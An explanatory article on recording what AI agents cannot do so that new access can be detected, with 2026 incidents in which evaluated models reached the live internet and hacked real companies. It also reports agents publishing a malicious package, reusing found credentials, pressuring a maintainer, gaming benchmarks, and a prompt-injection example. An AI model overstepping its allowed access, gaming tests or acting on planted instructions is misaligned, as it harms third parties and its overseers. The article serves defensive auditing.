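# Recording What an AI System Cannot Do in Order to Detect New Access

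## What a record of "cannot" contains and why it reveals new access

Software agents built on AI models can read files, run programs and send messages, and their operators usually write down what each agent may do. A record of absence lists what the system cannot do, including the tools it lacks, the machines it cannot reach and the tasks its model cannot perform. Its main use is to detect new access. If the record was accurate when written and the system later does something listed in it, the system has gained an ability or access since then. An administrator may have granted it on purpose, or it may have resulted from an error or an attack. The observation shows that the record is out of date, but not which of these happened.

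How much this is worth depends on what "cannot" meant in the first place, and people use the word for several quite different claims.

### Agents, tools, servers and skills

A large language model on its own produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Each action goes through a *tool*, a function the model can request by name, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a user asks an agent to document some source code. The agent software sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model requests a certain file, and the software reads it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the software stops it, for instance on a timeout. The model itself never accesses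 the disk or the network, so a record of what the agent cannot do has to start from the software around the model.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Separate programs called servers offer the tools, and a host application connects the agent to them. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host application is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. Often, however, nothing confines the servers. Bühler and colleagues point out that many run as local subprocesses of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. A server that advertises only a map-lookup tool may therefore be able to read any file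 its user can read.

An *agent skill* is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and acts on. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, a text document with a name, a description and whatever guidance the author wants to give. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as giving it the standing to direct the agent. Installation adds no privilege that the session lacked. A new skill can therefore change what the agent does with its tools without changing the tool list.

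An invoice assistant, for example, is an agent that reads supplier invoices from a folder and checks them against one accounting service. It needs to read files and contact that service's host. Its operators want to record that it can do nothing else.

### Ability, affordance, permission and reach

An *ability* belongs to the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The model in the invoice assistant can very likely write a persuasive letter to a supplier, and it would have that ability even if the company never connected it to anything.

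An *affordance* is an action that a system's surroundings make possible through tools, credentials and connections. The standard example is internet access, which comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. A system may have the skill to browse the web but be unable to do so now because it has no connection. The paper recommends an audit of every proposal to expand a system's affordances, since such a change alters what the system can do while the model stays the same.

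*Permission* is a matter of policy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the example of a social-media account to distinguish it from affordance. An AI system may have technical access to the site, so that it can read posts, but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, so the permission has no effect until someone connects the system. A record that tracks only permissions would miss that change.

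*Reach* is everything the system can bring about, by any route. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can still get the sum if it can browse to an online calculator. Some routes involve changing the access rules. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey, Saltzer and Schroeder consider whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he may change the list of people with access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on.

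Access can also come through programs that act on someone's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, at a commercial timesharing company. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. In the standard terms, as given in lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023), the user lacked permission but had authority, meaning the ability to cause the effect.

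Hardy traced the fault to two sources of authority that the compiler could not keep apart. Security engineers say a program has *ambient authority* when it can use any right it holds without specifying which one. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, gives the example of Unix file access, where a program that opens a file does not choose which credentials to present. Most agents work this way too. Pandey and colleagues apply both terms to skills, which use the agent's ambient authority and can turn the agent into a confused deputy that acts against its own user.

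In Hardy's story, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence. This matters for a record of what a system cannot do because the change to one program gave every user who could run it more access, although nobody had changed those users' own permissions.

The literature uses "capability" inconsistently. In Saltzer and Schroeder, it is an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, while in the MCP documentation it is a protocol feature that a client or server supports. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word for actions that a system can carry out autonomously with its tools, and counts the system's components and design as affordances. A manifest entry reading "capability: none" is therefore nearly untestable unless the manifest defines the term.

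### Four claims inside "it cannot do X"

Suppose the record for the invoice assistant contains the line "cannot send mail". The line might be based on any of four reasons, and a different event would make each one false.

**No tool exists for it.** This statement becomes false as soon as any route to the effect appears, even if its name doesn't include "mail". The route could come from a new server or from a general-purpose tool that was there all along, such as a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Pandey and colleagues observe that most other kinds of access are largely reachable through a shell. Once an agent can run commands on a machine with a network connection, an operator can conclude very little from the absence of a dedicated mail tool.

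**Policy forbids it.** A tool may exist, but software refuses the call, which is a real barrier. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. The claim "policy forbids it" is false when a rule covers one route to an action but another remains open. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, a rule against reading a folder of private keys stops the agent's file-reading tool, but a shell command can still print the same key. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code describes a second control, a sandbox that the operating system enforces on shell commands and every process they start. The sandbox does not govern the built-in reading tool, so "policy forbids reading the keys" is true only if both controls are in place. The guide adds that users can widen the sandbox's read access through their own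 settings.

**The model lacks the ability.** This would be an odd claim about mail, but it might be reasonable about finding a flaw in the accounting service's software, at least for a weak model. The claim becomes false if a better prompt, extra reference material or a helpful tool lets the model succeed. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that has no skill at cyberattacks but may show some once its instructions include the manual for attack software. A newer model can also make the claim false as soon as the operator switches to it, even if every tool and rule stays the same.

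**The model was told not to.** Strictly, this describes an instruction rather than an inability. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries but don't change what the program allows. A "cannot" based on an instruction fails when the model disregards the instruction, misreads it, or follows competing text planted by an attacker. Microsoft tested prompt-only safety rules in 2026 with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and internal, and Microsoft was introducing a product that enforces rules outside the model. But even one violation shows that an instruction doesn't make an action impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* mentions an agent that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. Bühler and colleagues,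 describing what appears to be the same incident, attribute it partly to the agent's access to the database.

A useful record includes the reason for each entry. An instruction telling the model not to do something can be recorded as a note on expected behaviour, but an operator who records it as a lack of access will eventually mistake disobedience for new access.

### Why a closed list detects more than a list of prohibitions

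An operator can write the record as a closed list, which names what the system may do and treats everything else as denied, or as a list of prohibitions, which names what the system must not do and leaves the rest open. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the closed list is safer because its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a closed list tends to refuse something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody may notice in normal use.

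The same asymmetry makes a closed list useful for detecting new access. The list implies that the system cannot take any action it doesn't name, so observing an unnamed action contradicts the record. A list of prohibitions implies nothing about the actions it leaves out. If the invoice assistant's record reads only "must not delete files", a log entry showing that it sent mail doesn't contradict the record, and an operator comparing the two would see nothing to investigate.

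In *AgentBound*, Bühler and colleagues define a fixed vocabulary of 18 kinds of access for MCP servers, from reading files to using the microphone. A server's manifest names the kinds it needs, and the enforcing software starts the server with no other privileges. Their example manifest for a web-fetching server names only outgoing network access. Because the vocabulary is fixed, the manifest also declares that the server lacks the other 17 kinds, without the server's author having to think of each one.

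Some lists of allowed tools don't limit an agent to the tools listed. Anthropic's kit for building agents has a setting called `allowed_tools`, which only approves the listed tools in advance. Anthropic warns that in one permission mode, which bypasses approval, an agent whose list includes only file reading can still write files and run commands. The similarly named field in the agent skills format also marks tools as pre-approved, and Pandey and colleagues call it a grant rather than a restriction. An operator who read either list as a full inventory would record unlisted tools as unavailable without evidence that they are.

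A closed list also detects more when it is short. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* is that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires, chiefly to limit damage from accidents and errors. This also helps detection, because if the operators of the invoice assistant had allowed it to contact any host to save trouble later, a connection to an unknown machine would match the record.

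Prohibitions are still useful alongside a closed list of permissions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code applies deny rules before allow rules, and that an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. A prohibition therefore stays in force when someone later adds permissions, even carelessly. A closed list also doesn't distinguish access that nobody needed, which explains most absences, from access the system must never have. Someone can extend the list if the assistant later needs to write files, but if there is an explicit ban on reading credentials, that person knows to stop and ask before allowing it.

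### Comparing the record with what happens

Five sets make the comparison exact.

- *V* is the vocabulary, all the actions that the record distinguishes.
- *D* is the set of declared actions, those that the record lists as possible.
- *N* is the rest of *V*, the actions that the record claims are absent.
- *R* is the set of actions in *V* that the system can really bring about, its reach.
- *O* is the set of actions in *V* that someone has observed it carry out, in logs, traces or tests.

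The record is correct only if *R* and *N* have no member in common. Nobody can inspect *R* directly, but the system was able to do whatever it did, so *O* lies inside *R*, provided the logs are accurate and attribute each action to the right program. A single action in both *O* and *N* is therefore also in *R*, which shows that the record is false. A blocked attempt does not count, since the action never took place.

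This test does not depend on knowing the agent's intent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a file that websites publish for visiting agents, similarly argues that an explicit contract lets a site base enforcement on whether an agent is following the rules instead of whether it means harm. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the comparison to individual tools, checking each tool's description against the effects that appear when it runs. It stores each mismatch as a fact, and a separate policy layer decides whether to warn or block.

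For the invoice assistant, *V* has eight actions and *D* has two, which leaves six negative claims in *N*. Suppose the week's log shows that the assistant read invoices, contacted the accounting service, and once contacted another host.

| Action in *V* | Record | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | declared | seen | consistent |
| Contact the listed host | declared | seen | consistent |
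| Contact other hosts | claimed absent | seen | disproved |
| Write files | claimed absent | not seen | untested |
| Delete files | claimed absent | not seen | untested |
| Run commands | claimed absent | not seen | untested |
| Read credentials | claimed absent | not seen | untested |
| Send mail | claimed absent | not seen | untested |

The log disproves one claim and neither confirms nor disproves the other five. A prudent operator would trust those five somewhat less than before, since whatever allowed the connection to an unfamiliar host may have allowed other access too, but the log does not establish this. If the record was accurate when it was written, the access is new, and somebody or something has since granted the assistant a connection. If nobody checked the claim before recording it, the connection may have been there all along.

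If the log had shown no other host, that would have proved nothing about *R*. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that normal use does not include attempts at improper access, so an unwanted path can stay open for years without leaving a trace. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 published skills and found evidence that half of them could run shell commands, but when they ran nearly all of the skills once in a sandbox, they saw shell use in about one in twelve. Showing that *R* and *N* are disjoint is much harder. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it means having anticipated every possible threat.

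The choice of *V* limits what any comparison can find. Bühler and colleagues reproduce the code of a malicious map server that quietly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. If *V* contains only "use the network", that server stays within its declaration. But if *V* separates the listed host from all others, as the invoice assistant's does, the comparison detects the first connection to the attacker's machine. No vocabulary of this kind can detect misuse of an action that *D* already contains. For example, an assistant that sends false figures to the accounting service still contacts only the listed host.

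## How a system comes to have access that nobody recorded

An operator who finds a mismatch between the log and the record still has to work out where the extra access came from. In most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, somebody had given it by accident, by leaving a network connection open, storing a password where an agent could read it, or describing a tool incompletely. The record was therefore wrong from the start. Some access arrives later, for instance when a server changes the definition of a tool that a user has already approved.

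### Test environments with an open internet connection

The largest group of cases comes from security tests of AI models. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret text, called the flag. Irregular, a security firm, builds and runs these exercises for several AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had reached the internet during a test with Irregular and broken into real systems.

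Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an incident on 21 July 2026. A permitted internal service had given its agents internet access they were not meant to have, and the agents had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's model, could have obtained internet access, and by 24 July they had found three incidents across six runs. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although one of the three was hard to reach, and published the findings on 30 July.

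In all six runs, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the environment online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the environment, knew this. Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, which is plausible because one wrote the prompt and the other ran the environment it described.

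Three different models were involved, and what they did varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target whose name matched the domain of a real website. In four runs it failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** found fictional instructions telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
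- **An internal research model** could not reach its target either, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

A fourth incident came to light in August. In a September reassessment, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026 after being unable to abort its task. The July review had missed this run because it covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, and another set also had access. Staff noticed the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. If investigators use the record to decide where to look for unrecorded access, they will skip the places where the record is wrong. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated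 to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet use, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The April runs, the earliest in the July report, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January run for about seven. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted first had not detected anything. A congressional letter to Anthropic, published on a U.S. House website, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The criticism is harsh, but the dates support it, since the review started only after OpenAI's announcement.

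**OpenAI** learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, and the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain. One model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI does not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's statement mentions that model only in connection with a separate British test.

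Meta disclosed its case, which involved the model Muse Spark 1.1, on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta told the Associated Press that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). One of Mann's sources said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

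Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by Irregular. Google had known since the end of July but decided that it did not need to disclose this publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). By Google's account, which Willison quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, the model ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information.

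The open connection is a better candidate for a common cause than the one Irregular proposes. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, before Google's confirmation and Anthropic's fourth case, traces the disclosed incidents to one evaluation scenario, in which the fictional company's name turned out to match a little-known real domain. That explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the malicious package had nothing to do with a shared name.

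The firm Irregular checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but this check missed one. The firm also points out that people register new domains all the time, so an unused name may be taken by next month. A claim that "no real system has this name" can therefore become false even if nobody changes the test environment.

### Checks that would have exposed the connection

Anthropic lists several measures that would have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Either company could have validated every internet path before the evaluations began, monitored the logs in real time, or reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The prompts could also have stated which systems were in scope, but none did.

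Of these, validating the paths seems to take by far the least work. One successful connection from inside the environment to an outside address would have disproved "no internet access" before any model started work. Every path needs to be tested, though, because a blocked connection on one machine is little evidence that the machine next to it is blocked too.

Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. The logs of a hacking exercise are also full of real attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. This is a fair objection to any monitor that has to tell permitted attacks from unpermitted ones. It is weaker when the system is recorded as having no internet access at all, because any completed connection to a public address then contradicts the record, whatever the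 model used it for.

An alarm on the barrier would not have helped either, because the models used a connection that was already open and there was no break-in to detect. Irregular insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction to the same effect.

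It is now less clear how far the false statement in the prompt caused the attacks. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked mainly because they had been told there was no internet, and so took the real systems they met to be part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew the strong form of this claim because it had rested on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. By then, researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within its original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

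So a correct prompt might have stopped some of these runs but probably not all of them. Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor, like the model, concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A check on network destinations avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

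Since then, Anthropic has set requirements for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### Intended access with unstated limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month for a different reason. Its staff had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to put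 pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But it did not explain what the agents could use the internet for, which AISI lists as one possible cause. AISI had accepted the same risk with earlier models, which had the same access, and by its own account did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

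AISI found the problem much sooner than Irregular's customers found theirs. The activity began on 25 July and ran until the 28th, when the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". That is slightly too strong for AISI, which had general monitoring that worked but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

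An entry as broad as "use the internet" would have covered all 19 actions. Detecting them would have required separate entries for downloading software, opening an account and writing to a stranger. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks.

Web access is easy to under-declare because people tend to think of it as reading. A manifest entry such as "can look up information online" leaves out the edits, messages and forms that many web pages also accept. Willison describes a group of OpenAI agents, given supposedly controlled web access for a research benchmark, that discovered they could edit public wikis and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation later confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis too. In October the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents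 had used a form on the US State Department's website to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which were processed.

### Credentials that an agent finds or inherits

A credential is anything that proves a right to use an account, such as a password or an access token. An agent can use any credential it can read, even if nobody issued it to that agent. A list of the credentials issued to an agent may therefore be accurate and still understate what the agent can access.

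In AISI's test, agents inherited access from other agents. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. A list of the agents' accounts made before the first run would have been inaccurate by the start of the later runs, although nobody had changed the configuration.

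Other agents found credentials that people had left exposed. In two of the three Gemini intrusions, the model took them from a public repository, and in the third it guessed passwords until one worked. In these cases the model already had internet access, and the credentials let it into systems that it could not have entered with a connection alone. An operator who discovers an undeclared connection should therefore ask what the agent could have obtained through it.

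The invoice assistant could acquire a credential without internet access. Its record lists "read files" as possible and "read credentials" as absent. If an employee saves a spreadsheet containing a password in the invoice folder, the second entry becomes false, even though the assistant, its tools and its permissions have not changed. To keep that entry true, the operators would have to search the folder for passwords regularly. In test environments, deleting the accounts and files that each run creates would prevent later runs from inheriting much of the access left by earlier ones, as long as staff know about all of those accounts and files.

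### General-purpose tools

Operators usually provide a general tool for one purpose, but it works for many others. This showed up in late 2025, when CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for tasks that agents had solved in unintended ways. An AI-based tool searched the transcripts and people checked each success it flagged, though it may have missed some cases.

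In SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, an agent must fix real faults in open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages a task required. But the software's developers fixed these faults long ago, so an agent that can download the current version can read the fix. OpenAI's o3 did this in 2 of 498 tasks. It used the shell to fetch newer code from GitHub, or had the package installer download the latest release and then read the source. No other model in the comparison solved a task this way, though Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at later changes stored in the project's own history without reaching the official fix.

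The package installer is harder for a record-keeper to deal with than GitHub. Blocking GitHub would have closed one route to the newer code, but the installer also delivers that code, and it was the reason for allowing internet access. To close the second route, CAISI would have needed to restrict which versions the installer could fetch.

On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, agents used their shell and Python tools to find published solutions. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once. CAISI also found that agents had read one challenge's answer in a configuration file that somebody had left in the environment by mistake. They could do that without an internet connection, because they only needed to be able to read files.

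Some of CAISI's findings concern how a test is scored, not access to information. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a particular software flaw and show that they have done so by causing some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Several models caused the effect by other means. GPT-4o, for example, overwhelmed the server with endless random data. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic tests but would not have worked as real repairs, such as removing a failing check. The designers had wrongly assumed that the models had no other way to produce the result.

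On most of the benchmarks, failed attempts were much more common than successful ones, which were rare. The failures still suggest which claims that a system lacks access should be tested first. The successes came mostly from newer models on Cybench, so a better agent may be able to use a loophole that no agent has used yet.

### Harmless tools that combine into a leak

A system can sometimes do something that nobody recorded even when every tool does what its description promises. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two ordinary requests. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then asks it to publish the whole project on GitHub. The configuration file contains a private key for an online service, so publishing the project makes the key public. The researchers observed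 this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

A manifest for the file tool would list copying files, and a manifest for the publishing tool would list sending a project to GitHub. Both would be accurate, but the statement "Cannot disclose a private key", which looks true of either tool alone, would be false for the system as a whole. In the notation of the five sets, *R* for a pair of tools can contain actions that are in neither tool's own *R*.

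This leak is hard to predict from the manifests because it depends on what happens to be in the file. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed, system-wide policy could prevent it only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, which users would soon disable. The check therefore has to track the data itself. A scan for keys just before publication would have caught this leak. Putting a dummy key in a project and asking the agent to publish the project would have shown beforehand that the leak was possible.

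The same paper describes a simpler problem, in which a tool does more than its description covers. In its example, a tool described as writing content to a file also sends the name of the operation and the length of the content to a metrics service. The length of a file reveals little, but the undisclosed transmission may matter to a company with confidential source code. An operator who built a record from tool descriptions would miss it, but could find it by reading the code, if available, or by checking a log of outgoing connections. People who write agent skills leave out access in much the same way.

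### Calls with undocumented parameters

When an agent calls a tool, it supplies *parameters*, such as the path of a file to read. The tool's documentation lists parameters, but the server behind the tool may accept others. If the documentation for a file tool lists only a path, but the server also accepts a "delete" parameter, the agent can delete files even if the record lists deletion as something it cannot do.

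*HALLPERM*, a paper by Alam, Ahad and colleagues from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tested whether models would guess such parameters. The researchers wrote six tools, five of which had hidden parameters that would do something risky, such as deleting files or turning off a sandbox. The sixth, a weather tool, was a control. They gave 16 models tasks that called for the hidden functions, in four styles of wording and under two system prompts, for a total of 768 cases. They report two rates, which should not be confused.

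The *implicit privilege escalation rate* is the share of cases in which the model's call contained at least one risky hidden parameter. It was 0.78%, or 6 of 768 cases. All six came from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen 2.5). None came from the eight proprietary models.

The *semantic risk rate* is the share of cases in which the model's text claimed some privilege that the documented tool does not offer. A keyword filter picked out candidates and a second model judged them. The rate was 65.95%, but it measures what models wrote, not any access they gained. In the paper's example, a user asks for code to run outside the sandbox. The model makes a normal call with no hidden parameter and announces that the code will run outside the sandbox. The server would still run it inside, so the model's statement is false and the record of what the system can do remains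 correct.

The set-up encouraged both kinds of behaviour. The tasks asked for things the documented tools could not do, and one of the two prompts told the model to try its best anyway. The other prompt forbade undocumented parameters. The paper reports that the first rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60% under this stricter prompt, but six cases are far too few to support a conclusion. The second rate rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. Because the researchers built the tools themselves, their results cannot show how many real servers accept undocumented parameters.

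The fault lies mainly with the server, because a model's guess has no effect if the server rejects every parameter missing from its documentation. For a record of absence, the observed set *O* should come from calls and their effects. An operator who counted an agent's own statements as observed actions would have reported new access in about two-thirds of these cases, and nearly all of it would have been imaginary.

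### Recorded claims and actual access

The entries in the second column are the claims that an operator would reasonably have written down in each case.

| Route | Recorded claim | Actual situation | Check that would have shown the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured environment (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google) | No internet access | An open connection | Trying to connect to outside addresses from every machine before the first run |
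| Permitted internal service (OpenAI) | No internet access | The service provided a way out | Testing what each permitted service can reach |
| Intended access without stated limits (AISI) | Internet access for downloading tools | Agents could open accounts and contact strangers | Comparing live traffic with a list of permitted destinations and actions |
| Inherited credentials (AISI, Google) | Only the accounts issued for the run | Usable credentials within the agent's reach | Searching for readable credentials before each run, and matching every login to an issued account |
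| General-purpose tool (CAISI) | Internet access for installing packages | Newer code and published answers were available | Trying to fetch the answer with the agent's own tools |
| Combined tools (Adam and colleagues) | One tool copies files, another publishes projects | Together they could publish a private key | Asking the agent to publish a project that contains a dummy key |
| Undisclosed effect (Adam and colleagues) | The tool writes a file | It also sends data to a metrics service | Reading the code or logging outgoing connections |
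| Undocumented parameter (Alam and colleagues) | Only the documented functions | The server accepts further parameters | Sending an unlisted parameter and confirming that the server refuses it |

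## Taking the inventory and writing the manifest

The inventory starts from the running system, because a record of the intended system can be wrong from the start. The operator first lists everything the agent can call, read or log in with, then writes down what the agent may do and what it cannot do.

### Listing what the agent has

The operator begins by listing the tools. An MCP client learns what a server offers by sending a `tools/list` request, and the operator can send the same request to every server the agent uses. The request should carry the agent's own credential, because Anthropic's protocol lets a server return different tools depending on the authorization it receives. An administrator's login may return more tools than the agent would get, and a test account may return fewer. Long lists also arrive in pages, so an operator who stops after the first page will record tools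 on later pages as absent.

A server's list could also once differ between connections. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision ended this, though a server on an older version may still do it. Each list now also specifies how long clients may reuse a stored copy, so the operator should request a fresh list and note the time. No server's list includes the tools built into the agent software, such as file reading or a shell. The operator has to take those from the software's configuration, along with any installed skills and their scripts.

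The inventory next covers data sources and prompts, which a tool list omits. An MCP server can offer *resources*, which are data such as files or database records, and *prompts*, which are ready-made instructions for the model. Resources and prompts have separate list requests, as do resource templates, which are patterns that each stand for a family of addresses. According to the November 2025 reference (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a tool may return a link to a resource that the resource list leaves out. Asking the server again won't solve this, so the operator can either read the server's code or record the data source as open-ended and make no claim about what it lacks.

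Credentials take longer to inventory because many appear in no list. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports. One report contains a planted instruction to read the developer's cloud credentials from a file in the home directory, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent needs no new privileges because it runs with the developer's own, and the logs show ordinary tool calls. A search for credentials therefore has to cover environment variables, configuration files, the home directory, signed-in browser sessions and every folder the agent can read. The operator records each credential's account, what that account can do and when the credential expires. A token's name is poor evidence of its rights, so it is better to check them with the service that issued it.

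A second pass that starts from actions instead of lists catches some of what the first missed. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg (2026) retells a story from a conference talk by Michael Forrester of Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had given the agent no email tool. The agent wrote a PowerShell script and sent the mail through Outlook, using the employee's access. Greenberg advises picking one action and writing down every route to it. For email, the routes are the mail tool, the shell, a browser already signed in to webmail, and any token with mail rights. The operator then notes whose identity each route uses with the mail service, since that determines what the service will accept. The tool may use an account with narrow rights, while the shell and the browser act as the employee.

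The last thing to list is other agents. Some agents start *sub-agents* and hand them part of a task, so the first agent's reach includes whatever a sub-agent does on request. According to an unofficial guide to Claude Code by brewpirate, sub-agents there inherit the main session's permission mode when they start, but a user can later change the mode of an individual sub-agent. If so, an inventory of the main agent alone can go out of date mid-session. Each sub-agent needs its own inventory, unless the operator prevents the main agent from starting sub-agents.

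### Tool, effect or resource

These lists contain names that mean little outside the system, such as `post_query` or `ACCT_TOKEN`. The operator has to translate them into the vocabulary *V* before anyone can compare them with a log. An entry in *V* can name a tool, an effect or a resource, and that choice determines what would contradict the entry.

Product settings mostly control access by tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets users write a rule for a whole tool or narrow it with a specifier in parentheses. `Bash` covers every shell command, while `Bash(npm run lint)`, an allow rule in Anthropic's example settings file, covers only one. The same file denies `Bash(curl *)`, which blocks a common program for fetching web pages. Such rules are easy to write and check, but they are weak evidence that a system can't do something. "No tool named `send_mail`" stays true when someone installs a tool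 named `notify` that sends mail, and a Python script can fetch a page without `curl`.

An entry that names an effect, such as "send mail", applies whatever the tool is called. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) define entries this way in *SkillGuard*, a permission system for agent skills, and keep a separate table that translates each agent's tool names into these effects. They ran the system on three coding agents and had to adjust only the table for each one.

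Resource entries also name the object of the action, such as a folder or a host. They catch more, but someone has to maintain them, and moving a folder can set off a false alarm. For detecting new access, it is probably best to write permissions narrowly and absences broadly. The permission "may read files in the invoice folder" leaves every other read undeclared, and a single write anywhere contradicts the absence "cannot write files".

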